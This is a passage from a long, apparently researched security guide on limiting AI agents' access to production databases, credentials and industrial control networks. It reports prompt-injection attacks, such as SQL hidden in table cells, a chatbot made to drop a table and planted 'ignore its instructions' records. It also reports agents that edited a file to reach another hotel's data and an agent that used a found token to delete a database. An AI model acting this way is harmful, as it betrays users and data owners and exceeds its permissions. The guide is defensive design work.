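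A call can satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. Both of Podala Narasimha's rules refuse zero replicas but accept one, and a busy shop that needs 20 replicas of checkout would fail almost as badly with one as with none. In the NOMOS tests, the agent never paid the attacker, but in 8 of 288 attacks it sent the money to someone else the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

Tighter limits help where the danger is predictable. An administrator could set a minimum number of copies for each service, or limit how much one call may change that number. But no list of limits will cover every bad decision. Podala Narasimha concedes that a policy cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise, and he relies on review and reversible changes.

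He also separates the agent that reads logs from the agent that plans changes. The log reader has no internet access and no tools that change anything, and the planner receives only its summary. An instruction injected into a log can then influence a change only through that summary. The log reader could still produce a misleading summary, so this reduces the risk without removing it.

### Too many approvals

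Claude Code users paid less attention to approval prompts as they saw more of them, and the same would soon happen with a gateway that required human approval for every call.

The usual solution is to ask reviewers for approval less often. The three tiers remove approval prompts for reading and turn many changes into pull requests, which engineers review anyway. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates widened the agent's rights and would have needed approval. Fewer prompts should let reviewers give each one more attention, but none of these studies measured whether reviewers became more careful. The perfect result with human review in the Progent tests is weak evidence of how an engineer would handle a request at three in the morning. It is safer to refuse the most damaging operations outright, as Podala Narasimha does with deletions in production.

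### One place for all the credentials

The gateway and its tool servers hold the credentials that the agents no longer have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that collecting API keys and sensitive data in one system makes it an attractive target. A flaw in the gateway or policy engine could also expose everything behind it.

Without a gateway, credentials are often scattered among files that agents can read, which is how the PocketOS agent found its token. A gateway keeps them in a central store, which is easier to guard and search. Several measures limit the damage if that store fails. Each tool server can have its own narrow account, so that breaking into the one that reads logs doesn't give access to the one that restarts services. Credentials can expire within minutes. The second check at the target still applies, provided that it covers the tool servers' accounts.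 Revoking an agent's identity at the gateway also cuts it off from every tool at once.

If the gateway goes down, calls should fail instead of bypassing it. The agents then stop working, possibly in the middle of an incident, so engineers need separate access to the systems they maintain.

Delay is a smaller problem. *SecureClaw* reports roughly 13 to 32 milliseconds for a simple policy check and about 150 to 170 for a more elaborate distributed one, compared with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for the model to respond. Checks that call another model add more overhead. Li and colleagues measured 1.63× for ToolFence, which uses a model to write its rules and to review steps the rules don't cover.

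### Open-ended jobs and agents that use a screen

A gateway can grant the least privilege only if someone knows what the job requires. This is easy to know for an agent that restarts three named services, but hard for an assistant that does whatever its user asks. Progent's policies adapt to each request but sometimes omit a tool that the job turns out to need. NOMOS's fixed rules are more predictable, but they block legitimate requests that nobody foresaw. Christodorescu and colleagues consider erasing the agent's context and writing a new policy for every task, which would be secure but would make the agent forget what it had learned.

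General-purpose tools are also hard to write rules for. If the gateway offers a tool that runs any shell command, the argument is code, and a rule would have to predict what that code will do. *LEANGUARD* treats shell commands as calls whose effect it cannot determine. If a tool only restarts a service, the gateway can check the service name.

Some agents work by looking at a screen, moving the pointer and typing. When a gateway receives "click at this position", the instruction doesn't show whether the button saves a draft or deletes an account. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover such agents. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce. A request to delete an account looks the same however the agent triggered it. The approach needs website developers to explain what their requests mean, and it works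 only for programs that communicate through web requests.

For production systems, the simplest answer is to avoid both difficulties by giving the agent a few narrow tools whose arguments a rule can check, and leaving open-ended work and screen control to agents that cannot reach anything important.

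## How can an agent use production data without a database connection?

A developer can write a database query in advance and offer it to the agent as a tool. For example, the agent supplies an order number, and a tool server that holds the database password runs the query and returns the order's status. *Tools*, a documentation page for Google's MCP Toolbox, shows how to set this up. In its example, the agent fills in an airline code and a flight number, and the fixed query returns at most ten flights.

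Moving the password to a tool server does not by itself restrict which queries an agent can run. The Toolbox's ready-made `postgres-execute-sql` tool runs any SQL the agent sends, so an agent with no database connection of its own can still do whatever the tool server's account can do. Google considers such tools typically safe only when a developer is in the loop, and calls letting a model run arbitrary queries in production "highly dangerous".

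### From free SQL to fixed queries

The table lists the main options from widest to narrowest. A replica is a copy of the database that continuously receives changes made to the live one. A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table.

| Access | What it stops | What it leaves open | Work it makes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free SQL on the live database | Only what the account's permissions forbid | Deletion, disclosure, overload | None |
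| Free SQL under a read-only role | Changes to the data | Disclosure of every readable table, overload | Corrections, refunds, cancellations |
| Free SQL on a replica | Changes, and most of the load on the live database | Disclosure of everything in the copy | Changes, and questions about the last few seconds |
| Queries on restricted views | Reading hidden tables and columns | Bulk reading of what the views show, slow queries | Questions that need a hidden column |
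| Fixed endpoints with typed parameters | Every query that no developer wrote | Slow harvesting, misleading text in the results | Questions that nobody foresaw |

A read-only database role is safer than a filter that looks for forbidden commands. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes an agent that turns questions into SQL, with a guard that blocks nine kinds of statement, including `insert`, `delete` and `drop`. Such a guard can miss a deletion because a `SELECT` in PostgreSQL can call a stored function that deletes rows, even if the word "delete" doesn't appear in the query. A read-only role would still prevent the deletion, unless the function runs with its owner's permissions.

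A replica protects the live database from slow queries, but those queries would slow down other programs, which often read from the same replica. It also can't replace a backup, because a deletion on the live database normally reaches the replica within seconds.

### Overload and disclosure with read-only access

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that answer analytical questions by writing SQL and, in most cases, other code. Four were open source, and two were commercial services from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. The team prepared 350 attacks using 14 techniques and ran 3,075 tests. No system blocked every technique.

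Some attacks changed no data and broke no access rule. For example, an agent asked to compare every customer with every similar customer in a table of 30 million may join the table to itself, which could make the database consider up to 900 trillion pairs. In one test, an open-source agent called LAMBDA combined two tables of 13.8 million rows without a condition to link them. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query, and it stopped responding for 30 minutes. Attempts to trigger a single very resource-intensive query succeeded in 4% to 60% of cases on the open-source systems, 24% on Databricks and 12% on BigQuery.

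Read-only queries can also be combined to disclose data that no single query reveals. For example, an attacker could ask for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's tax. A rule that refuses totals for small groups would not catch this, because both groups are large. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. With fixed endpoints, the developer can at least check in advance which totals someone could subtract from each other.

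### Instructions stored in the data

In an early study, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), an attacker typed `DROP TABLE users CASCADE` into a chatbot connected to a database, and the chatbot deleted the table. A plain-English request to change John Doe's phone number also worked. The researchers then told the model not to allow statements that modify the database, but they were able to bypass that instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that the chatbot's account could use every table and run any type of statement. A read-only role would have stopped both changes.

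It would not have stopped another attack from the same study, in which the attacker added a record with a command for the model to ignore its instructions and answer that there were no job postings. A user who later asked about jobs could get that answer, and the attack only required the chatbot to read the record.

Wang and colleagues tested newer systems by hiding SQL in table cells or column comments. The hidden SQL led to an unauthorised effect in up to 48% of attempts on the open-source systems and 24% on BigQuery, but none on Databricks. Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so small differences mean little. On one of the open-source systems, the rate ranged from 24% to 48% across four models.

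False information worked better than hidden commands on the commercial services. For example, an attacker might upload a document with a rule to multiply all revenue by 1.5, contradicting the description in the database. Attacks that exploited the agent's preference for documents over tables succeeded in 80% of attempts on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. Database permissions cannot prevent these attacks, because the agent gives the wrong answer after reading only what it is allowed to read.

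A large database is not obviously harder to attack. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) found no consistent relationship between database size and the number of queries an attacker needed for a successful injection.

### Controls inside the database

The following PostgreSQL example, written for illustration, creates an account for an agent's tool server and limits what it can read.

```
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

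CREATE VIEW order_status AS
  SELECT order_number, status, shipped_on,
         '*****' || right(phone, 3) AS phone
  FROM orders;

GRANT SELECT ON order_status TO support_agent;
ALTER ROLE support_agent SET statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The role can read the view but has no privileges on the `orders` table, so a query that names the table fails. The view leaves out addresses and payment details and masks all but the last three digits of the phone number. The timeout cancels any statement that runs for more than five seconds.

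That timeout is only a default, so an agent that can send arbitrary SQL could turn it off for the session by first sending `SET statement_timeout = 0`. With fixed queries, the agent can't send that command.

Row limits such as `LIMIT 50` have a similar gap, because a query can join a million email addresses into one value and return it as a single row. *CT0* (2026), which tests a cybersecurity model on investigating incidents, therefore also limited the size of the results. Its agent had read-only access and could run six queries, each limited to five seconds, 50 rows and 18,000 characters, so it could read at most 300 rows in one investigation.

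Masking can happen in the database or later, in the tool server. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel-management system whose tool server hides phone numbers and email addresses and reduces dates of birth to the year. Guests' names stay visible because staff need to know who is arriving. In a sample of 500 records, no unmasked phone number or email address got through. The tool server recognises sensitive columns by name, which is reasonable when developers write all the queries. An agent that wrote its own SQL could avoid this mask by renaming the `phone` column in its query, but it could not avoid a mask applied in the database view that way.

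Row-level security limits which rows a query can reach:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

PostgreSQL now adds the policy's condition to every query that reads `orders`. If the setting `app.customer_id` is 4711, then `SELECT * FROM orders` returns only that customer's orders. The second line applies the policy to the table's owner, whom PostgreSQL normally exempts. A view reads the table with the rights of the view's owner, so without that line, the `order_status` view could show every customer's orders if the same account owned the view and the table. Superusers bypass the policy even with that line, so neither the view's owner nor the tool server's account should be a superuser.

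### Row rules behind a shared account

A gateway or tool server usually logs in to the database with one account for all users, so a rule that restricts rows by account name treats every user the same. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent's shared account can open the table of taxpayers' personal details, so the user receives records that their own account could not open.

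The database therefore needs the end user's identity with each request. The tool server can take it from the signed login token and pass it on at the start of the transaction, for example with `SET LOCAL app.customer_id = '4711'`. Google's Toolbox has a similar feature, called authenticated parameters, which fills in the user's ID from the token and does not let the agent supply a value.

Baig and colleagues tested what happens when the model chooses whose data to request. They ran agents on eight model configurations, with a task for one hotel and a user who had rights to three. In one version, the tool for reading reservations took a hotel number, and the server checked that the user had rights to that hotel. The user then asked for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. The agent requested them in 26 of 41 trials, and the server granted every request. In the other 15 trials,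 all with GPT-5.6 models, the agent did not request them.

The user had rights to all three hotels, so these reads exceeded the task but not the user's permissions. The same access is more serious when the request comes from an attacker. With injected instructions, the tool returned another hotel's data in 46 of 132 trials, none of which involved Claude or GPT-5.6 models.

Baig and colleagues then removed the hotel number from the tool, so that no call could name another hotel. Agents still obtained another hotel's data in 12 of 56 trials with the comparison request. They had access to a command line and changed the file that recorded which hotel they were working for. A signed token would have prevented this, because an agent cannot forge the signature.

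A written instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data also worked in all 33 trials with the comparison request. But 15 of those trials used the GPT-5.6 models, which had not requested another hotel's data even without the instruction. Removing the parameter and protecting the user's identity gives a result that does not depend on the model.

Several details can undo a row rule:

- **Free SQL.** An agent that writes its own SQL could change `app.customer_id` to another customer's number. Microsoft's SQL Server can lock such a value for the rest of the connection, but PostgreSQL's custom settings and MySQL's user variables have no such lock.
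- **Reused connections.** Programs often keep database connections open and share them. If the previous user's identity is still set, the next user gets the wrong rows. In PostgreSQL, `SET LOCAL` avoids this because the value lasts only until the transaction ends. Baig and colleagues opened a new connection for each request instead, which took 638 milliseconds over their network, about 21 times as long as a typical query.
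- **Joined tables.** A rule on reservations does not protect a guest register that a query joins to it. In the hotel database's worst case, 15.72% of the rows in one table pointed to records belonging to another hotel. Every such record that the researchers inspected contained a name and a phone number.
- **Missing values.** In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel number, so the rule hid them from everyone. An agent that added up that table would report too low a total, without any error message.

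Row rules can also be slow. On the hotel system's largest indexed table, one way of writing the rule took 57 times as long as another because it kept the database from using the index efficiently.

Baig and colleagues' production system filters data in the application, so code that bypasses the filter could read every hotel's data. On a local copy, they tried a stronger arrangement in which the database account can read only views, and the database refused a query that named an underlying table.

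### Telling the model what it may read

An organisation might instead give the model a list of permissions and rely on it to write only permitted queries. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models on 53 databases. Each model received a question, a description of the database and the permissions of a role such as sales analyst, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

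On BIRD, a collection of large real-world databases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 7.7% of cases, GPT-5 in 10.5%, and Snowflake's specialised SQL model in 65.1%. On LiveSQLBench, which is harder and includes changes to data, GPT-5 broke them in 17.8% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The figures overstate how often a model tried to read forbidden data, because they include cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query that used only permitted columns. About two thirds of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD were of this kind. The database would run such a query, and the user would get an answer to a different question from the one they asked.

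Hiding the forbidden tables and columns from the model did not consistently reduce violations. DeepSeek's violation rate on BIRD fell from 49.9% to 40.1%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5-mini guessed the names of real forbidden columns about twice as often as when it could see them.

Extra training reduced one model's violation rate on a simpler set of databases from about 50% to 5.6%, but it also reduced the share of permitted questions the model answered correctly, from 60.5% to 45.2%.

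Fei and colleagues conclude that the database should enforce the permissions. They add that improving the model's choice of queries is still worthwhile, because rejecting a query protects the data but leaves the user without an answer.

### An order lookup limited to one row

For example, a shop with two million orders might have a support agent that needs to tell customers where their parcels are. The agent gets one endpoint, which takes an order number and returns one row. The gateway allows 60 calls an hour.

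The most that the agent can disclose is the number of rows per call multiplied by the number of calls in the period:

```
exposure = rows per call × calls per period
         = 1 × 60 × 24
         = 1,440 rows a day

1,440 / 2,000,000 = 0.072% of the table
```

An attacker with full control of the agent would need about 3.8 years to copy the table, but could copy all of it with one query if the agent had unrestricted read-only SQL access.

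| Design | Most rows in a day | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Free SQL, read-only | 2,000,000 | 100% |
| Ten rows per call, 60 calls an hour | 14,400 | 0.72% |
| One row per call, 60 calls an hour | 1,440 | 0.072% |
| The same, with a separate limit for each of 100 sessions | 144,000 | 7.2% |
| One row per call, only for a logged-in customer with three orders | 3 | 0.00015% |

The limit has to apply to the agent as a whole, because an attacker could get around a limit on each chat session by opening more sessions. However, a shop whose agent looks up 200 orders an hour would reach the shared limit after 18 minutes. An administrator can avoid this by setting the limit slightly above the number of lookups in the busiest hour in the logs.

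The calculation treats all rows as equal, which they are not. An attacker might want only one celebrity's address, and a single call could return it. The last design in the table deals with this by adding the customer's identity to the query:

```
SELECT status, shipped_on, carrier
FROM orders
WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2
LIMIT 1
```

The agent supplies only the order number, `$1`. The tool server takes `$2` from the login token. The query is parameterised, so SQL in the order number cannot change it.

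The query also returns no free text, only a status code, a date and the name of a carrier from a fixed list. These fields leave little room for instructions aimed at the agent. If the query included the delivery note, a customer could write such instructions there. An agent allowed to write its own SQL queries on the same table could usually read the note.

### Changes to production data

None of the read-only options lets an agent correct an address or cancel an order. The safest way to allow changes is for the agent to propose them. For example, the agent's account can add rows to a table of refund requests but cannot approve them. An employee approves or rejects each request, and a separate program with its own account pays the approved refunds.

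In a dry run, the tool server runs the update inside a transaction, counts the affected rows and rolls the transaction back. If the agent meant to correct one order and the count is 40,000, the mistake is obvious before any change is committed. Fei and colleagues used rolled-back transactions or temporary databases to run the SQL their models wrote.

Rollbacks have limits. In MySQL, `DROP TABLE` takes effect immediately, even inside a transaction, so a dry run would delete the table. A rollback also cannot recall an email that the update caused another program to send. Customers may have to wait until the dry run ends to change the same rows. Doing the dry run on a recent copy of the database avoids most of these problems.

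For frequent small changes, a narrow update endpoint can replace individual approval:

```
UPDATE orders SET delivery_date = $1
WHERE order_number = $2 AND customer_id = $3 AND status = 'open'
```

This endpoint can change only the delivery date of one customer's open order. The tool server should check that the date is plausible and commit the change only if it affects exactly one row. The hourly limit also applies, so a faulty agent could change at most 60 dates before someone reviews the log at the end of the hour.

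Deletion needs more care. With soft deletion, the endpoint sets the row's `deleted_at` column and leaves the row in place. Staff can undo a mistake by clearing the column, and a scheduled job under another account permanently deletes the row after, say, 30 days. The agent's account does not have permission to run `DELETE`.

Every query then has to leave out the rows marked as deleted, and developers sometimes forget. Baig and colleagues found that the hotel system's configuration wrongly listed one table as not using soft deletion, so the system's tools returned deleted records. They now compare the configuration with the live database on every test run. Filtering out deleted rows also slowed their queries, probably because no index covered both the hotel number and the deletion date.

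Soft deletion protects rows but not the disk they are stored on. At PocketOS, a single token could delete the database and the backups the customer could see. Backups should therefore be in a separate cloud account whose credentials are never on a machine the agent can reach. The live system may need permission to add new backups, but it should not be able to delete or overwrite old ones.

### Do fixed endpoints defeat the purpose?

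Analysts want agents so that they can ask questions nobody prepared for. A sales manager can't use an order lookup to find out whether late deliveries led to more returns last spring. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) criticises designs that restrict agents to predefined queries, because developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need.

A fixed endpoint can allow more than a single lookup. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows a customer analysis tool in which the agent chooses from approved market segments, columns and functions. With five segments, four columns and three functions, the agent could run 60 different queries, even if it picked only one of each. Google's Toolbox also lets the agent choose table and column names, but it inserts them directly into the SQL. Google warns that this makes SQL injection possible and advises developers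 to list the allowed values.

Such tools still cannot answer every question. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an agent that writes a query but never receives the result, which goes straight to the user. Text hidden in the database then cannot influence the model. But the agent also cannot judge whether the data answers the question, which makes it much less useful for analysis. Asking the user to approve every transfer of data is also impractical, because there would be too many approval requests.

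*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes controlling where data may flow instead of which queries the agent may run. One such rule would keep unchecked database text out of the model's prompt. The agent could then write new queries, but someone would still have to decide which text counts as checked.

The objection is largely right for exploratory work, where it is better to give analysts a separate copy of the data without names, contact details or free-text notes. Their agent can write free-form SQL on this copy but can read only the rows the analyst is allowed to see. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise recommends read-only roles, masking and access limited to what the user may see. The copy needs time limits, and the agent should have no tool that sends data outside the company. Combining permitted answers could still reveal something about an individual, so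 an organisation has to decide which analysts may take that risk.

A support agent does not need this freedom, because customers mostly ask the same few questions. When the logs show that the agent often fails to answer a new question, such as whether a parcel can go to a neighbour, a developer can add an endpoint for that question.

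## How can an agent use plant data without a path into the control network?

A plant can copy its measurements to the business network and let the agent read only that copy. The agent can then answer questions about pumps and tanks, but it has no connection through which to command a PLC. This resembles the analysts' copy of a production database, but a plant can enforce the separation more strictly because engineers can install a link that physically cannot carry anything back to the control network.

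### From the sensor to the agent

Suppose an agent at a waterworks has to forecast when a pump will need maintenance. A pressure reading would reach it in five steps:

1. A sensor measures the pressure behind the pump, and a PLC reads the sensor.
2. The SCADA software collects the value from the PLC and shows it to the operators.
3. The historian stores the value with the time.
4. A one-way gateway copies selected values to a second historian. This one sits in the industrial DMZ, a buffer network between the control network and the office that no direct connection may cross.
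5. The agent, on the business network, requests the values through a web API on the second historian, which checks the agent's login.

The last two steps follow *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with seven partner agencies. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), announced it on 15 January 2026. Under the guidance, industrial protocols stay inside the control network, and standard encrypted protocols are used to exchange data with the office. The API can be as narrow as the order lookup in a shop. For example, it could take a pump number and a period and return only that pump's readings.

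Engineers also have to choose which data to export. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams stay useful to attackers for a long time. A single pressure reading goes out of date quickly, but a model trained on the readings may retain them. A forecast for one pump might need its pressure, vibration and motor current, but none of the diagrams. As with the order lookup, it is safer to leave out free text, such as operators' notes and alarm comments.

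An exact copy of plant data can still be wrong if the sensor readings are false. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) point out in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* that many sensors cannot prove their identity, so an attacker inside the plant could replay or fake their readings. The gateway would pass on the false values. For the most critical processes, they suggest a separate network to monitor the sensors.

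### Data diodes and firewall rules

The one-way gateway in step 4 can be a firewall or a data diode. A firewall filters traffic by rules, and an administrator can write one that lets the historian open outward connections and refuses all inward ones. Traffic still flows both ways, because when the historian opens an ordinary connection to a server in the DMZ, the server's replies come back through it. An attacker who controls the server controls what those replies contain.

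A data diode lets data leave the plant network but not enter it. OT Security Notes (2026) describes a sending device on the plant side and a receiving device on the other, joined by a single optical fibre that carries light in only one direction. An attacker who takes over the receiving device cannot send anything to the plant through this link, and an administrator cannot reverse the link by mistake.

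This is a problem for most network programs, which expect replies. TCP, the protocol under most web and database traffic, requires the receiver to acknowledge the data. The sending device therefore acts as a proxy. It acknowledges the data to the historian and passes the contents across the fibre, and the receiving device then opens a new connection to the copy. Databases need special replication software for the same reason.

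| | Firewall rule | Data diode |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces the direction | Software settings | The absence of a return path |
| Replies to the plant | Possible on permitted connections | Impossible |
| Effect of a configuration mistake | Can open a path inwards | Can stop or corrupt the export |
| Remote repair over the same link | Possible | Impossible |

NCSC accepts software rules and one-way protocols as the simplest way to make traffic one-way, and suggests hardware for sites where the threat or risk is high. A diode controls only the direction of traffic, so it doesn't check whether the exported values are correct or whether the plant should have exported them. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a 2015 paper, describes diodes as well suited for copying data and for monitoring systems, but not as a direct replacement for firewalls.

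A diode also protects only the link it sits on. NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may not appear on the network diagram even though it is part of the network's edge. If a supplier has left such a link on a pumping station, an attacker can use it to bypass the diode.

A one-way gateway's position also affects what it protects. Stouffer and colleagues give the example of a one-way gateway between Purdue levels 2 and 3. It would protect the PLCs and SCADA from an intruder in the site-wide systems, but those systems could no longer send production orders down automatically. In the waterworks example, the diode sits higher, between the historian and the DMZ, so site-wide systems can still communicate with SCADA, and an intruder in those systems might reach SCADA.

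### Zones and conduits

Engineers can use IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial automation security, to plan these links. They group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define each permitted communication path between zones as a conduit. Purdue levels rank equipment by its distance from the machinery, but zones can also separate equipment on the same level. For example, a waterworks could put its chlorine dosing system in its own zone even though the system's PLC is on the same level as the PLC for an ordinary pump.

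An illustrative plan for the waterworks might permit these conduits:

| Conduit | Direction of data | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Control zone to historian | Outwards | Readings and alarms |
| Historian to industrial DMZ | Outwards, through a diode | Selected readings |
| Business network and DMZ historian | Both ways | API requests and their answers |
| Jump host and control zone | Both ways, at agreed times | Maintenance sessions by named engineers |
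| Safety system to control zone | Outwards | Status |

The agent may use only the conduit between the business network and the DMZ historian. Every remote maintenance session must pass through the jump host, a hardened computer in the DMZ.

Firewalls can enforce the plan where no diode is necessary. Stouffer and colleagues advise allowing connections only between neighbouring levels or zones, so that a device on level 4 cannot communicate directly with levels 2, 1 or 0. They also advise making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones, which many plants neglect. An agent in the office would have no direct route to a PLC even if it knew the PLC's address.

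NCSC goes further and suggests dividing zones until, for instance, a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. Some firewalls can also inspect industrial commands and distinguish a read from a write. They have to decrypt encrypted traffic first, so an attacker who takes over such a firewall could read or change everything that passes through it.

### The guidance of December 2025 and April 2026

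The nine agencies that advised against using language models for safety decisions gave their architectural advice in the same document, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December 2025. For an agent, the main points are:

- The plant should push data out, so that the AI system needs no lasting access to the control network.
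- Data on its way to the business network should use one-way transfer and pass through audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores where staff can check what leaves.
- A new connection needs approval and should go through the existing DMZ or jump host instead of a route of its own.

The same document advises keeping a person in the loop and a fallback to conventional operation. An agent can usually work within these limits, because language models mostly run at the business levels anyway. The advice is voluntary and comes without test results. It mostly applies long-standing OT practice to a new kind of software, so there is more reason to trust the network advice than any claim about how well AI will perform under it.

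On 29 April 2026, five US departments and agencies published CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Zero trust means checking each request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide covers operational technology in general, and it warns that applying office IT methods wholesale would be neither reasonable nor feasible, because plants have old equipment and cannot tolerate interruptions. It too favors systems that send data out and accept few incoming connections.

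Two of its recommendations matter particularly for agents. The first is to keep the plant's logins separate from the office's. Attackers known as Volt Typhoon have stolen office credentials in bulk, and accounts shared between the two networks could let an intruder cross from one to the other. An office agent that came across the password to a shared account would be in the same position as the agent at PocketOS. The second is to set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. A monitoring program could then read the pressure but not change the set point, provided that the equipment supports such permissions, which many older controllers don't.

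CISA also warns against buying equipment whose only protection is an air gap, meaning it has no network connection. Staff who cannot send a file over the network may bring it in on a USB stick, which can carry malware.

### How advice returns to the plant

Suppose the agent concludes from the exported readings that a bearing in pump 2 will fail within three weeks. It can write a recommendation, but it cannot stop the pump. A maintenance planner checks the recommendation against the pump's own instruments and decides whether to open a work order under the plant's existing change management process.

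For a change to the control system itself, that process is demanding. CISA's zero trust guide describes a review board that examines a proposed change from five angles:

- whether it is technically sound
- whether it could affect the safety systems
- whether it exceeds the physical limits of the equipment
- how it would disrupt production
- what it would cost to maintain

Managers then authorise the change, and staff back up the whole system immediately before and after making it. If an agent suggests a new control program for the pumps, the suggestion should go through the same reviews as an engineer's. A small adjustment to a set point is often part of an operator's normal work, and the operator can make it after checking the reasons for it.

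The operator who enters the advice might still mistype a value, or approve suggestions out of habit after the first fifty were right. The screen should therefore show the readings behind the advice and how old they are. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate would ideally put the displays that track an AI system's performance on the operators' existing screens, but a diode prevents an agent in the office from sending its results there. A separate monitor on the business network, placed beside the operator's desk, can show those results without opening a path into the control network.

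### A set point within fixed limits

Retyping works for a few changes a day. For more frequent small adjustments, a fixed program that contains no AI model can run inside the control network, accept the set point the agent requests, and apply limits that the agent cannot change.

For example, engineers at the waterworks might decide that the pressure in one district may be anywhere from 3.0 to 4.0 bar, and that the set point may move by at most 0.1 bar every five minutes:

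```
every 5 minutes:
  if an operator has pressed stop:             hold
  if the request is missing or out of date:    hold
  if the request is below 3.0 or above 4.0:    reject it and alert an operator
  otherwise: move toward the request by at most 0.1 bar
```

If the set point is 3.2 bar and the agent requests 3.9, the change takes 35 minutes:

```
steps = (3.9 − 3.2) / 0.1 = 7
time  = 7 × 5 minutes     = 35 minutes
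```

| Minutes after the request | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set point, in bar | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

An operator who hears a pipe knocking after 17 minutes can press stop, and the set point stays at 3.5 bar. The operator can also lower it at once, because the rate limit applies only to the agent's requests. If the agent omits the decimal point and requests 39 bar, the program rejects the request. A similar check would have caught the error in NIST's example, where an operator typed 100 instead of 10.

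The program should also compare the measured pressure with the set point. If a valve sticks at 3.4 bar, raising the set point further will not help, and the pressure may jump when the valve comes free. A reading from a second sensor makes this comparison more reliable.

The limits cap the damage but don't ensure that the agent chooses well. An attacker who controlled the agent could hold the district at 4.0 bar all day, or move the set point up or down every five minutes, 288 times a day, which might wear out a valve. Engineers can limit the number of reversals. They also have to consider combinations, because two set points that are harmless separately can do damage together, such as a high pump pressure and a nearly closed valve. The upper limit should be below the point where harm begins. In PLCBench's heated process, harm began below the point where the automatic trip acted.

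### Getting the request into the plant

The program needs to receive a number from outside, so this design has a narrow path inwards. The program could collect the request from a mailbox in the DMZ, so that the connection starts inside the plant, as NCSC advises. The mailbox's reply would still carry data in, so the program should accept only one fixed format, such as a pressure, a time and a serial number, and discard everything else.

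A flaw in the code that reads the message could still let an attacker in. A second diode pointing inwards doesn't prevent this, because the dangerous content travels in the direction that diode allows. NCSC advises against building two-way communication from a pair of opposite diodes with ordinary software behind them. For riskier sites, it describes cross-domain systems, in which hardware checks at least the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side reads it.

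NCSC also states that monitoring, analytics and business systems should not have direct control over plant equipment. It is debatable whether the fixed program satisfies this. The agent does not command the PLC, but its requests change the pressure without anyone approving each one. The December 2025 guidance is less strict. Where AI actively changes control logic, the guidance recommends safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or defined changes of state at which a person can step in. If a plant cannot justify a path into the control network, an operator can enter the requested value by hand.

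The program also needs a rule for what to do when new set points stop arriving. Stouffer and colleagues note that losing network communication can trigger a plant's fail-safe measures, so engineers should define how long equipment may run without it. Here the program might hold the last set point for 30 minutes and then return to the normal daily schedule. That way, the water supply does not depend on the agent, the model provider or the office network.

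### Separate safety systems

The safety instrumented system should take no requests from the agent or from the program that handles set points. CISA recommends separating control systems from safety systems on the network, and Stouffer and colleagues note that safety may require physical separation instead of a software rule. The plant can still export the safety system's status so that the agent can report a trip, but the agent should not be able to reset the trip or change its threshold.

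The simplest protection is a device that needs no network, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that would open at 4.5 bar whatever the set point program does. Many PLCs and safety controllers also have a physical key switch, which Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving in the "Run" position unless an engineer is reprogramming the device. The switch generally protects the program but leaves ordinary values writable. The agents in PLCBench could not reprogram the controllers but still did harm by changing values, so the key switch does not replace limits on set points.

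### The case for closed-loop control

The strict one-way design gives up some of the benefit that companies want from AI because it rules out closed-loop control, in which software measures the result of each adjustment and makes the next one without waiting for a person. Suppose the best water pressure changes with demand throughout the day. A system that adjusts the pressure every five minutes could save pumping energy and reduce leaks. An operator who had to approve all 288 adjustments a day would soon stop reading them, and approving a single daily average instead would lose most of the saving.

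Slow human control can also be dangerous, because a tired operator may respond late to falling pressure. Conventional controllers such as PLCs have run closed loops without human approval for decades, so it would be inconsistent to forbid a computer to adjust a pump.

The argument is sound, but it mostly supports small, fixed models inside the plant. Such a model takes the same few measurements each time and returns one number, so engineers can test it across the whole range of inputs. Some PLCs already run models like this. But they can become less accurate when the process changes, and CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise setting a minimum performance level below which the plant returns to conventional control. A language model adds randomness, exposure to injected text and a delay of seconds, and adjusting a pump does not require its broad ability to read and write.

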